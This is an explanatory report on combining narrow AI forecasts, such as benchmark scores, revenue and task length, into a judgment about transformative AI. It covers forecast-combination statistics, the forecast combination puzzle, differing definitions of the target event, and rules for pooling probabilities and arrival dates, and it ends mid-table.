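# Combining narrow AI forecasts into a judgment about transformative AI

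## What is being combined, and the steps involved

AI forecasting means predicting what AI will be able to do, and how it will change the world, by a given date. Most forecasts that anyone can check within a year or two are narrow. They concern the best model's score on a standard test (a benchmark), the length of task a model can finish, the revenue of the companies that sell the models, or the automation of a single occupation. Governments, funders and companies usually need to know something broader, such as how likely AI is to transform the economy by 2035. In this report, the broad event is the *target* and each narrow forecast is a *component forecast*. The methods for getting from components to a target come partly from statistics, where researchers have studied how to combine forecasts since the late 1960s, and partly from newer and much less settled research on AI.

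A survey from around the start of 2025 illustrates the difficulty. The group AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them with some background in AI, to forecast a set of indicators for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the outcomes. The median forecast for the best model's score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer chores, the median forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Half of the respondents also expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

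Suppose an official has all these numbers, plus a few forecasts of task length, and a minister asks for the probability of transformative AI by 2035. One component forecast was nearly exact, another was somewhat low, and the revenue forecast was low by almost half. The official cannot get a probability by averaging 40.7%, 72.6% and $30.4 billion.

### Combination and inference

People who talk about "combining forecasts" often run together two different operations.

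*Combination*, in the strict sense, merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. If ten people forecast the FrontierMath score, each forecast can eventually be compared with the actual score. Their errors are in the same unit, so when the forecasts are averaged, those that are too high offset those that are too low. The statistical literature is mainly about this kind of combination. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of it, starting from a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, and covers only forecasts from separate models "for a given time series". It excludes even reconciliation, a related technique that adjusts forecasts of parts and wholes until the parts add up.

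*Inference* takes forecasts of different quantities and works out the probability of some further event. It needs an extra ingredient, a set of conditional probabilities. Let C be the event that by 2030 AI can reliably carry out month-long software projects, and T the event that transformative AI arrives by 2035. Then

P(T) = P(T | C) × P(C) + P(T | not C) × P(not C).

Suppose two analysts agree that P(C) is 60%. One thinks T has a 50% chance if C happens and a 10% chance if it does not, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 34%. The other thinks software projects are a poor guide to the wider economy, puts the two conditional probabilities at 15% and 5%, and gets 11%. Their estimates of T differ threefold because they make different assumptions about the *link* between C and T. Better forecasts of C would not resolve this disagreement, since even if C became certain, their estimates would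 be 50% and 15%.

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-beating machines by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that a person can hold long timelines without expecting slow benchmark progress if they think benchmarks are a weak proxy for the target. It names this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

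AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that the survey's benchmark forecasts were about right, and that this would "naively" put the world roughly on track for the group's 2030 median. The qualification is warranted because respondents with later dates had just as good a record, so the same reasoning would confirm their dates too. One year of benchmark scores tests the component forecasts but barely tests the link between them and the arrival of transformative AI.

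Specialists have the same trouble. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported significant disagreement over what measurements of AI's research ability imply. Some people expect automated AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic. METR therefore ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute that asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions) directly what would follow from several hypothetical developments.

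### The basic tools

**Arrival dates.** A forecast of when something will happen is best given as a probability distribution over dates. The most convenient way to write it is as a cumulative curve F(t), the probability that the event has happened by year t. The curve never falls, and the median is the year it reaches 50%.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, built such a curve from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Each respondent to a timing question gave three years, each paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve from the gamma family to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. For machines better and cheaper than human workers at every task, the averaged curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, which leaves 40% for the twenty years between. Forecasters with the same median can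 differ widely about earlier dates. Two may both reach 50% in 2040 while one gives 5% by 2030 and the other 30%, and that difference matters most for a decision due in 2030.

**Error and variance.** For a measured quantity, the forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. On the four AI Digest benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecaster's errors were:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Error (points) |
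|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| OSWorld (computer chores) | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | +20.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |

The average error is about +6.6 points, a *bias* towards expecting too little. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the errors from their own mean, about 110 here, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 10 points. Four benchmarks are too few to estimate the bias or the variance well, but the distinction matters because averaging many forecasters can reduce the variance but not a bias they all share.

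Errors on other AI questions have been larger. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, LEAP's median expert predicted that accuracy on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

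The **correlation** between two forecasters' errors runs from −1 to 1 and measures the extent to which they miss in the same direction on the same questions. Suppose one forecaster misses on two benchmarks by +10 and −10 points. If a second forecaster also misses by +10 and −10, the correlation is 1 and their average is no better than either forecast alone. If the second misses by −10 and +10 instead, the correlation is −1 and their average is exactly right both times.

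Wang and colleagues note that forecasts seldom fall so conveniently on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods. For example, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. An average of those three groups' forecasts would also have been too slow.

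A forecaster is **calibrated** if events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Someone who gives 30% to each of twenty milestones should see about six of them happen; if twelve do, the probabilities were too low. Checking calibration takes many resolved questions, but transformative AI will arrive once or not at all, so the evidence has to come from other questions. Whether skill on those questions carries over to transformative AI is a matter of judgment.

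The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no events. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models in several areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up, so the score is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3, or about 0.26. That is slightly worse than answering 50% throughout, mostly because of the 30% forecast. Three questions are weak evidence of anyone's skill.

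### The targets

Forecasters use several names for the broad event, and the names do not refer to the same thing.

*Transformative AI* is the broadest. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which any one of three things would satisfy:

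- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition
- AI that could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages (as of 2016)
- surveillance, weapons or other AI-centred technology that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition

Neither version strictly implies the other. The rough one is about a change in society, which historians might confirm only long afterwards, while the jobs-and-wages test is about what systems can do. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the short definition misunderstand it.

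*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work, but each forecast uses its own test. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives LEAP's test, which requires a commercially available system. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

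Surveys use the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). Grace and colleagues define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and they tell respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The AI Digest survey used nearly the same words, but its readers disagree about what the definition covers. Epoch AI takes it to include robotics, while the AI Futures Project interprets it as every *cognitive* task.

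*Automated Coder* is a much narrower milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would rather give up its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. One company could reach this milestone with no visible effect on the wider economy.

Averaging three recent forecasts shows the problem with ignoring these differences. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which would replace a company's research staff and not just its coders, would likely arrive in 2027. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February, forecasters on the public platform Metaculus gave even odds of AGI by 2033. The median LEAP expert, answering in April or May, said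 2050. The mean of the three years is about 2037, but it isn't a forecast of when any particular event will happen.

The three forecasts could all turn out to be right, because their definitions and conditions differ. The Metaculus definition includes general robotic ability, which LEAP's leaves out, and 80,000 Hours criticises the Metaculus definition for not requiring long independent projects or original science. The 2027 date is conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. The 2050 date is conditional on most LEAP panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

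Such dates differ partly because forecasters have different stages of the process in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and its human authors checked and revised, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster than electric motors, so the old lag may be a poor guide, but a computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could still both be right.

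Forecasts of different targets can still constrain one another. If one event cannot happen without another, it cannot be more likely than the other to have happened by any given date. This gives a bound, which is weaker than an average but valid. Transformative AI is hard to place in such an ordering because it could come before or after AGI. Karnofsky meant it to be less restrictive than AGI, since a system that was brilliant at a few sciences and poor at everything else might be enough. Under the rough definition, it could also come well after AGI if institutions are slow to use the technology.

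### The order of the work

1. Fix the target, with a definition that someone could later check and with its conditions stated.
2. For each component, gather the rival forecasts of that one quantity and average them.
3. Where the rival forecasts are probabilities or arrival dates, pool the probabilities or the whole curves, since averaging headline years throws information away.
4. Put the benchmarks on a common scale, so that progress on one is comparable with progress on another.
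5. State the link from the components to the target, and use it to derive a date or a probability.
6. Estimate how far the forecasts share their errors, and widen the uncertainty to match.
7. Check that the resulting probabilities obey the rules of probability and the logical relations between the events, and repair them where they do not.
8. Weight whole timeline models against one another, and score the result against what happens.

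## Averaging forecasts of one quantity, and why equal weights are hard to beat

If two people forecast the same benchmark score every year and one has usually been a little closer, a combined forecast should give that person more weight. Bates and Granger worked out exactly how much more in 1969. But analysts who estimate the ideal weights from past results often do no better than those who weight the forecasts equally, and sometimes they do worse. This is in large part because there are too few past results to estimate the weights accurately, which is an acute problem for forecasts about AI.

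### The optimal weight

Assume that both forecasts are unbiased, so neither runs high or low on average. Call the standard deviations of their errors σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between the errors ρ. Put a weight w on the first forecast and 1 − w on the second. Since the weights sum to one, the combined forecast is unbiased too, and its error variance is

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

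The last term depends on the correlation. It is small when the errors are nearly unrelated and negative when they tend to go in opposite directions, which is when combining helps most. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Suppose σ₁ = 1, σ₂ = 1.2 and ρ = 0.6. Then ρσ₁σ₂ = 0.72, and w* = (1.44 − 0.72) / (1 + 1.44 − 1.44) = 0.72. Other weights give these results:

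| Weight on the better forecast | Error variance of the combination |
|---|---|
| 1 (better forecast alone) | 1.00 |
| 0.72 (optimal) | 0.92 |
| 0.59 (optimal if ρ were 0) | 0.94 |
| 0.5 (simple average) | 0.97 |
| 0 (worse forecast alone) | 1.44 |

Adding the worse forecast improves the result even though its error variance is 44% larger than that of the better one. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, remarks that this might have seemed counterintuitive when Bates and Granger first showed it. Combining the two helps because their errors are only partly the same, and the parts that differ tend to offset each other.

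The table also shows that V changes little near the best weight. In general, V(w) = V(w*) + D(w − w*)², where D is the denominator in the formula for w* and equals the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. Here D is 1 and the simple average misses the best weight by 0.22, so its V is only 0.22², or about 0.05, above the minimum.

If the correlation ρ is high enough, the formula gives the worse forecast a negative weight. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that both weights stay between zero and one only if ρ is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.83 here. At ρ = 0.8 the better forecast gets a weight of 0.92. At ρ = 0.9 it gets 1.29 and the worse forecast gets −0.29, so the combination starts from the better forecast and moves away from the worse one. An analyst who cannot tell a correlation of 0.8 from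 one of 0.9 therefore does not know whether the worse forecast should get a positive or a negative weight.

### What it costs to estimate the weight

An analyst doesn't know σ₁, σ₂ and ρ and has to estimate them from T past occasions with known outcomes, so the resulting weight will scatter around 0.72. By the formula above, this scatter adds D times the variance of the estimated weight to the expected error variance. Estimating the weight is equivalent to least-squares regression, so the variance of the estimate is about V(w*) / (T × D) by the standard regression formula. The D cancels, and the added variance is about V(w*)/T, or 0.92/T in the example.

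The best possible weight gives a variance 0.048 lower than the simple average does. The two methods break even when 0.92/T = 0.048, at T = 19, so estimated weights beat the simple average only after about 20 resolved forecasts. With ten, the estimated weight has a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the expected variance of the combination is 1.01, slightly worse than using the better forecast alone. If anything, the approximation understates the variance in small samples.

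Adding forecasters increases the estimation error, because there are more weights to estimate. Elliott and Liao (2025) show in *Combining Forecasts* that, with m forecasts and T resolved outcomes, estimating the weights raises the error variance by a fraction (m − 1)/T of its optimal value in the best case for the regression. With ten forecasters and a possible gain of 5% from optimal weights, the analyst would need 180 resolved outcomes to break even.

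A simpler method ignores the correlation and weights each forecast by the inverse of its error variance. In the example this gives the 0.59 in the table and captures about two thirds of the possible gain. The weight can also be estimated with much less scatter. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that scatter adds only about 0.15/T, and the method should overtake the simple average after roughly five outcomes. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) supports the same shortcut with simulations and a large-sample approximation. But the example favors this method because one forecaster really is better and stays better. If the two were equally good, estimating any weight at all would only add error.

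### The evidence

By the late 1980s, researchers in many fields had tried combining forecasts. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, lists over 200 works and calls the results "virtually unanimous" that combining forecasts improves accuracy, whether they come from judgment or from statistical models. Simple averages often did about as well as complex schemes. Clemen offers the review as a catalogue rather than a critique, so it is good evidence of how often researchers had seen the pattern, but not of how large the gains were.

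The name "forecast combination puzzle" comes from a 2004 study by the economists Stock and Watson. *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) describes an earlier comparison in which they applied 49 forecasting methods to a large number of US economic series. Combining the methods worked better than relying on single ones, and the plain mean and the median worked best. That comparison left out Bates and Granger's own weights, so it is evidence about the general pattern more than about their formula. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 2004 study used many single-predictor models of output growth in seven developed countries. The simple average was again among the top performers, along with other methods that adapt little to the data.

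The M competitions, public contests run by Spyros Makridakis, tested forecasting methods on much more data. The first covered 1,001 series and included two ways of combining forecasts. Both did well against the individual methods, and the simple average was the better of the two. The results of the fourth, M4, which had 100,000 series, were more mixed. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series and that the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts. But the method that came second overall learned its weights, using 42 statistical features of each series to decide how much weight to give each of nine standard models. Learned weights can therefore beat equal weights when there are tens of thousands of series to learn them from.

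Elliott ran a more direct test on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running quarterly survey about the US economy. The test used all 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had predicted real GDP in at least 15 of the same quarters. Elliott estimated the weights on the first two thirds of each group's shared record and scored them on the last third. The simple average beat the estimated optimal weights in 64% of the groups. When Elliott added a third method, the estimated weights came last 59% of the time.

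Elliott and Liao later repeated the exercise with a stricter requirement of more than 40 shared periods, which left 6,648 groups. This time the simple average won only about half the time. The two samples also differ in other ways, but the disadvantage of estimated weights should shrink as the record gets longer if estimation error causes it.

Estimated weights sometimes beat equal weights. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five procedures for estimating weights, and two were more accurate than the simple average. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues tested a range of schemes on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few beat the simple average for growth and unemployment, but the case for improvement was stronger for inflation. Equal weights are therefore usually, but not always, hard to beat, and nobody has a dependable way to tell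 beforehand which elaborate scheme will beat them.

Makridakis and Winkler found in *Averages of Forecasts* (1983) that averaging more methods improved accuracy and made it depend less on which methods they included. The returns diminish, though, since correlated forecasts carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Clemen cites one study in which most of the improvement came from the first two or three forecasts, and another that recommended consulting 6 to 20 forecasters.

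### Why the simple average holds up

Smith and Wallis attribute the puzzle to estimation error. Their argument is clearest when the best weight is one half, because the simple average already uses that weight and an estimate can only miss it or match it. They tested this with simulations and by re-examining one of Stock and Watson's data sets. In that data set, they judged the advantage of equal weights too small to matter in practice.

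Claeskens and colleagues locate a gap in the original derivation, which treats w as a fixed number. In practice the analyst computes w from data, often the same data that produced the forecasts, so w is itself random and may be correlated with them. If μ is the true value and y₁ and y₂ are the two forecasts, the expected value of the combination is then

μ + cov(w, y₁ − y₂).

Two unbiased forecasts can thus yield a biased combination. The variance usually rises as well, and the "optimal" combination is not guaranteed to beat the simple average or even the individual forecasts.

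To see how much this matters, Claeskens and colleagues simulated two forecasts of an artificial series a million times for each of several settings, with 30 past observations for estimating the weights. Three of the settings give these error variances:

| The two forecasts | Equal weights | Estimated weights, ignoring correlation | Estimated optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
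| One with 1.6 times the other's error variance | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| One with 2.3 times the other's error variance | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

The bias was negligible in every setting, so nearly all the harm from estimating weights comes from the extra variance. When the forecasts are equally good, estimating the full formula adds 3 to 4% to the error. When one forecast is much worse, estimated weights beat the simple average by up to about 15%, and in the last row the simple average does worse than the better forecast alone. Weights that ignore the correlation were never much worse than the best choice.

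Estimation error of a few percent can explain the puzzle only if the optimal weights don't offer large gains, so Elliott examined how large those gains can be. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, forecasters have similar error variances, and their errors are nearly always positively correlated. Elliott found one negative correlation among 1,229 pairs. If error variances are equal and neither correlations nor weights are negative, the error variance of a simple average is at most 11% above the optimum for three forecasts and 25% above it for four.

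The 11% case arises when forecasters A, B and C all have errors with variance 1, A's and B's errors are uncorrelated, and C's error has a correlation of 0.5 with each of theirs. The best combination then gives C zero weight and averages A and B, for a variance of 0.50. Averaging all three gives 0.556. But A's and B's errors are unlikely to be uncorrelated in practice, and if their correlation is 0.4, the possible gain over equal weights falls below 5%.

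Elliott and Liao extended this by drawing correlation patterns at random under the same kind of restrictions. For the great majority of patterns, the possible gain over equal weights was below 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 past outcomes, nearly all the possible gains were smaller than the expected loss from estimating the weights, and with 200 outcomes 90% still were. These results depend heavily on the restrictions. When Elliott and Liao allowed the optimal weights to be negative, estimated weights often beat equal weights with 100 outcomes.

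The argument so far assumes that the forecasters' relative skill stays the same. If it drifts, a regression on a long record estimates an average of the past best weights rather than the current best weights, while a regression on a short recent record has less data, so its estimates vary more. Qian and colleagues cite work by Hendry and Clements on structural breaks, which are sudden changes in the process that generates the data. When every model is wrong in some way and a break occurs, methods that aim for optimal weights can do worse than the simple average. Qian and colleagues also cite evidence that adjusting weights quickly in response to recent results can do more harm than adjusting them cautiously. In the European survey, the advantage of complicated schemes similarly became hard to discern once the data included the financial crisis.

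Another possibility is that better weights exist and the usual tests fail to detect them. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated combinations of two models in which the best weight on the first was 0.25, and tested whether optimized weights beat equal ones. The test detected the difference less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. A finding of "no significant improvement over the simple average" is therefore weak evidence that equal weights are best. Frazier and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the analyst fits the models and the weights in a single step. That requires control over the models, which nobody has when the forecasts are survey responses.

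Theorists have not settled how estimating the weights affects a combination's performance. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Zischke and others that, contrary to Claeskens and colleagues, estimating the weights adds no variability to measured performance in the limit of very long records. That result is of little use to someone with 30 observations, let alone five.

The published evidence may also overstate how well the simple average performs. Qian and colleagues point out that researchers usually screen the candidate forecasts before averaging them, and that professional forecasters do much of this screening themselves before submitting. Once the poor forecasts are gone, equal weights will naturally look sensible. An earlier version of the paper, Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), adds publication bias as another reason, since authors have little incentive to discuss the simple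 average at length when it does badly.

### When unequal weights pay

The safest departure from equal weights is to discard forecasts that are clearly poor. Suppose the earlier example gains a third forecaster, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.6 with those of each of the others. The error variance of the simple average rises from 0.97 to 2.31. Errors that large show up after a few outcomes, so the analyst can act on them without a long record. Wang and colleagues describe a screen that Lichtendahl and Winkler developed, which removes models that do worse than a naive benchmark and avoids pairing models whose errors are very highly correlated. Near-copies deserve the same suspicion as poor forecasts. If six of eight forecasts come from people who used the same spreadsheet, weighting each person equally gives that spreadsheet three quarters of the total weight.

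When there is no track record, a median or a trimmed mean (which drops the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging) limits the damage from an extreme forecast. Studies disagree about whether the mean or the median is more accurate in general. Trimming seems most useful when the forecasts are widely scattered.

*Shrinkage* is a compromise between estimated and equal weights. The analyst uses λ × 0.5 + (1 − λ) × ŵ, where ŵ is the estimated weight and λ runs from 0 (trust the estimate) to 1 (ignore it). In the two-forecaster example, the expected variance above the optimum is

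λ² × 0.048 + (1 − λ)² × 0.92/T.

The first term is the loss from leaning towards the wrong weight, and the second is the loss from scatter in the estimate. With T = 20, equal weights alone and the estimated weights alone do about equally well, each with a loss of a little under 0.05. Going halfway between them reduces the loss to about 0.024. With T = 5 the best λ is about 0.8, so the analyst should move only a fifth of the way from equal weights towards the estimate. Choosing λ takes judgment, because the best value depends on the same unknowns as the best weight. But a rough choice is good enough, and a short record calls for heavy shrinkage towards equal weights.

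A bolder option is to pick a small group and average only that. Elliott's third method in the test on professional forecasters did this, by computing the average of every possible subset of two or more forecasters and keeping the one with the best past record. It came last in only 12% of the groups, against 29% for the simple average. Elliott and Liao later compared the methods in simulations, and these are the error variances for eight forecasts and 100 past outcomes:

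| Method | Two useful forecasts, six near-copies | Random correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| Shrunk weights | 1.70 | 1.41 |
| Estimated optimal weights | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Best subset | 1.53 | 1.45 |

Elliott and Liao designed the case in the first column to be as bad as possible for the simple average. They think it is unlikely in practice, because an analyst would notice six almost identical forecasts. In the second column, the simple average and the shrunk weights perform equally well. Selecting a subset does about 3% worse than either, but it helps protect against a badly composed group.

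Qian and colleagues distinguish between *combining for adaptation*, where the realistic aim is to match the best single forecaster without knowing who it is, and *combining for improvement*, where a blend could beat every forecaster in the group. Learning how to combine the forecasts from past outcomes adds forecast error, and it adds much less under the first aim. With K forecasters and T outcomes, the added error is proportional to log(K)/T for adaptation and, when T is larger than K², to K log(1 + T/K)/T for improvement. For 5 forecasters and 50 outcomes, the second expression is about seven times the first, but this is only a rough guide because the formulas leave out constant factors.

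It takes many questions to establish which forecaster is better. Suppose the errors of the two earlier forecasters, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, are normal and independent from one question to the next. After four questions, the worse forecaster has the better record about one time in three. After twenty, it still does about one time in six. Luck matters more when there are many candidates. If ten equally skilled forecasters with independent errors answer four questions each, the one with the best record will typically show a mean squared error about a fifth of the true figure.

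### Why AI forecasts seldom qualify for estimated weights

The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents and four benchmarks with percentage scores. A regression cannot determine 420 weights from four outcomes. Weighting only two respondents would take about twenty outcomes, as in the example, but at one outcome a year that means twenty annual rounds on the same benchmark. The best score on Cybench was already 82% at the end of 2025, so it will stop being useful for distinguishing between forecasters long before then. Elliott and Liao note that a long, coherent series of forecasts is often hard to find even in economics, where the quarterly survey goes back to 1968.

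Analysts can get more outcomes by pooling errors across benchmarks, but a 10-point miss on a nearly solved benchmark does not mean the same as a 10-point miss on one where scores have barely begun to rise. A single strong model can also raise every score in the same year, so four benchmarks provide fewer than four independent tests of a forecaster.

Conditions also change. Weights fitted to the 18 months that Todd examined, when experts, superforecasters and the public all underestimated progress, would favour whoever expected the fastest progress. That would be right if forecasters are still too cautious, but not if they have since raised their expectations or if progress slows. We can't tell which is the case from the record alone, because it covers only one such period.

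Weighting also can't correct an error that all the forecasts share. If the weights are positive and sum to one, the combined forecast lies between the lowest and highest individual forecasts. If every forecast of AI companies' revenue for 2025 had been between $12 billion and $20 billion, no such weights could have produced the actual $30.4 billion. An analyst could add a constant to correct for past bias, as Granger and Ramanathan suggested in 1984, but would then have to estimate that constant too. The median forecaster's errors on the four AI Digest benchmarks averaged +6.6 points, but the standard error of that average would be about 6 points even if the errors were independent, so four outcomes are too few to justify even this correction.

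Wallis, building on a point of Granger's, describes a subtler flaw in the simple average. Suppose each of N forecasters combines a public signal, seen by everyone, with a private signal of their own. Averaging their forecasts leaves the weight on the public signal unchanged but divides the weight on each private signal by N, so the public signal gets too much weight. If all the signals are independent and have an error variance of 1, ten forecasters who each combine their two signals optimally will each have an error variance of 0.5, and their average will have 0.275. A forecaster who saw all eleven signals could achieve 0.09. Adding forecasters brings the average's error variance closer to 0.25 but never below it, because they all share the error in the public signal.

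Wallis shows that if the public forecast is known separately, moving the average away from it recovers the full accuracy. In this example, the ideal combination is 1.82 times the average minus 0.82 times the public forecast. Crowe found that a similar adjustment to published economic forecasts for 38 countries would have reduced errors by about 5%. In AI, the public forecast is often a widely shared chart with a trend line through it. But nobody has measured how much AI forecasters know beyond the chart, so the size of any adjustment would be a guess and could easily make the average worse.

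For a single AI quantity, a plain mean or median is the sensible default, after screening the forecasts on the basis of reasons rather than track records. An analyst can check that the forecasters answered the same question, with the same deadline and the same rules about what counts. The analyst can also drop forecasts that events have overtaken, such as LEAP's 14% for LiveCodeBench Pro once a model had reached 33%, since the best score on record cannot fall. Judgment can sometimes support unequal weights, as when people weigh whole timeline models against one another, but those weights reflect an opinion about the methods and are not estimated by regression.

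The case for equal weights applies only to forecasts of the same quantity. Every study of the puzzle compares methods on a common outcome, and the algebra assumes that all the forecasts scatter around one true value. If half of a group forecasts an event that happens in 2030 and the other half forecasts one that happens in 2045, adding more unbiased forecasters to both halves brings the average closer to a date between 2037 and 2038, more than seven years from either event.

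## Combining probabilities and arrival dates

The main question in combining forecasts of a score is how to weight them. For forecasts of an event, the analyst also has to choose how to average the probabilities, and different methods can give results that differ almost twofold even when every forecaster has the same weight. Arrival dates require a further choice between averaging the probabilities at each date and averaging the dates at each probability.

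### Four pooling rules

Suppose n forecasters give probabilities p₁ to pₙ for the same event and have weights w₁ to wₙ that sum to one. The *linear pool* is the weighted mean:

P = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ.

The *logarithmic pool* works with odds, o = p/(1 − p), so that a probability of 80% becomes odds of 4 and 20% becomes odds of 0.25. The pooled odds are

O = o₁^w₁ × … × oₙ^wₙ,

and P = O/(1 + O) converts them back to a probability. With equal weights, O is the geometric mean of the odds. The *median* is simply the middle forecast.

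For arrival dates, each forecaster has a cumulative curve Fᵢ(t). The linear pool is the average of the curves at each date:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t).

For the logarithmic pool, the analyst raises each forecaster's probability density to the power wᵢ, multiplies the results together and rescales the product so that it sums to one. The remaining rule, *averaging quantiles*, starts from a fixed probability u. The analyst finds the year Tᵢ(u) in which each curve reaches u, and averages the years:

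T(u) = w₁T₁(u) + … + wₙTₙ(u).

On a graph with dates along the bottom, the linear pool averages the curves vertically, and quantile averaging averages them horizontally. An analyst can also take medians instead of averages in either direction.

Here are the results for three equally weighted forecasters who give 1%, 30% and 80%, and for two variations in which one of them is more extreme:

| Rule | 1%, 30%, 80% | 0.1%, 30%, 80% | 1%, 30%, 99% |
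|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool (mean) | 37% | 37% | 43% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 11% | 43% |

The rules differ mainly in how much an extreme forecast affects the result. An analyst who uses the mean reasons as if one of the three forecasters is right and each is equally likely to be. Whether the sceptic says 1% or 0.1% then makes little difference, since either way there is a two-thirds chance that the sceptic is wrong. With the median, a forecast's distance from the middle has no effect, only which side it is on.

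With the geometric mean of odds, moving the sceptic's forecast from 1% to 0.1% makes the sceptic's case count as ten times stronger and roughly halves the pooled probability. That is reasonable if the sceptic has evidence worth a factor of ten, but people who type 0.1% into a survey often mean little more than "very unlikely". A single forecast of 0% would force the pool to 0%, so analysts replace zeros with a small number, and the result depends heavily on which number they choose. If the third forecaster says 0%, replacing it with 1% gives a pooled probability of 21%, 0.1% gives 11%, and 0.01% gives 5%. Some forecasting groups limit this effect by trimming the forecasts before they take the geometric mean.

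The choice also depends on how one scores errors. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that for the Brier score and a family of related measures, the linear pool beats the average score of its members by an amount that depends only on how much the members disagree. For forecasts of 1%, 30% and 80%, the gain in Brier score is 0.11 whether or not the event happens. The logarithmic pool has the same property for the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This score penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Krüger also shows that equal weights are optimal for the linear pool if all the forecasters have the same expected score and every pair disagrees by the same expected amount.

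### Whole distributions

The rules diverge further on arrival dates. Suppose forecaster A's distribution for some milestone is a normal curve centred on 2032 with a standard deviation of 4 years, and forecaster B's is centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 8 years. A gives a 31% chance of arrival by 2030, and B gives 0.6%. Pooling them with equal weights gives:

| Rule | By 2030 | Median | By 2050 | Standard deviation |
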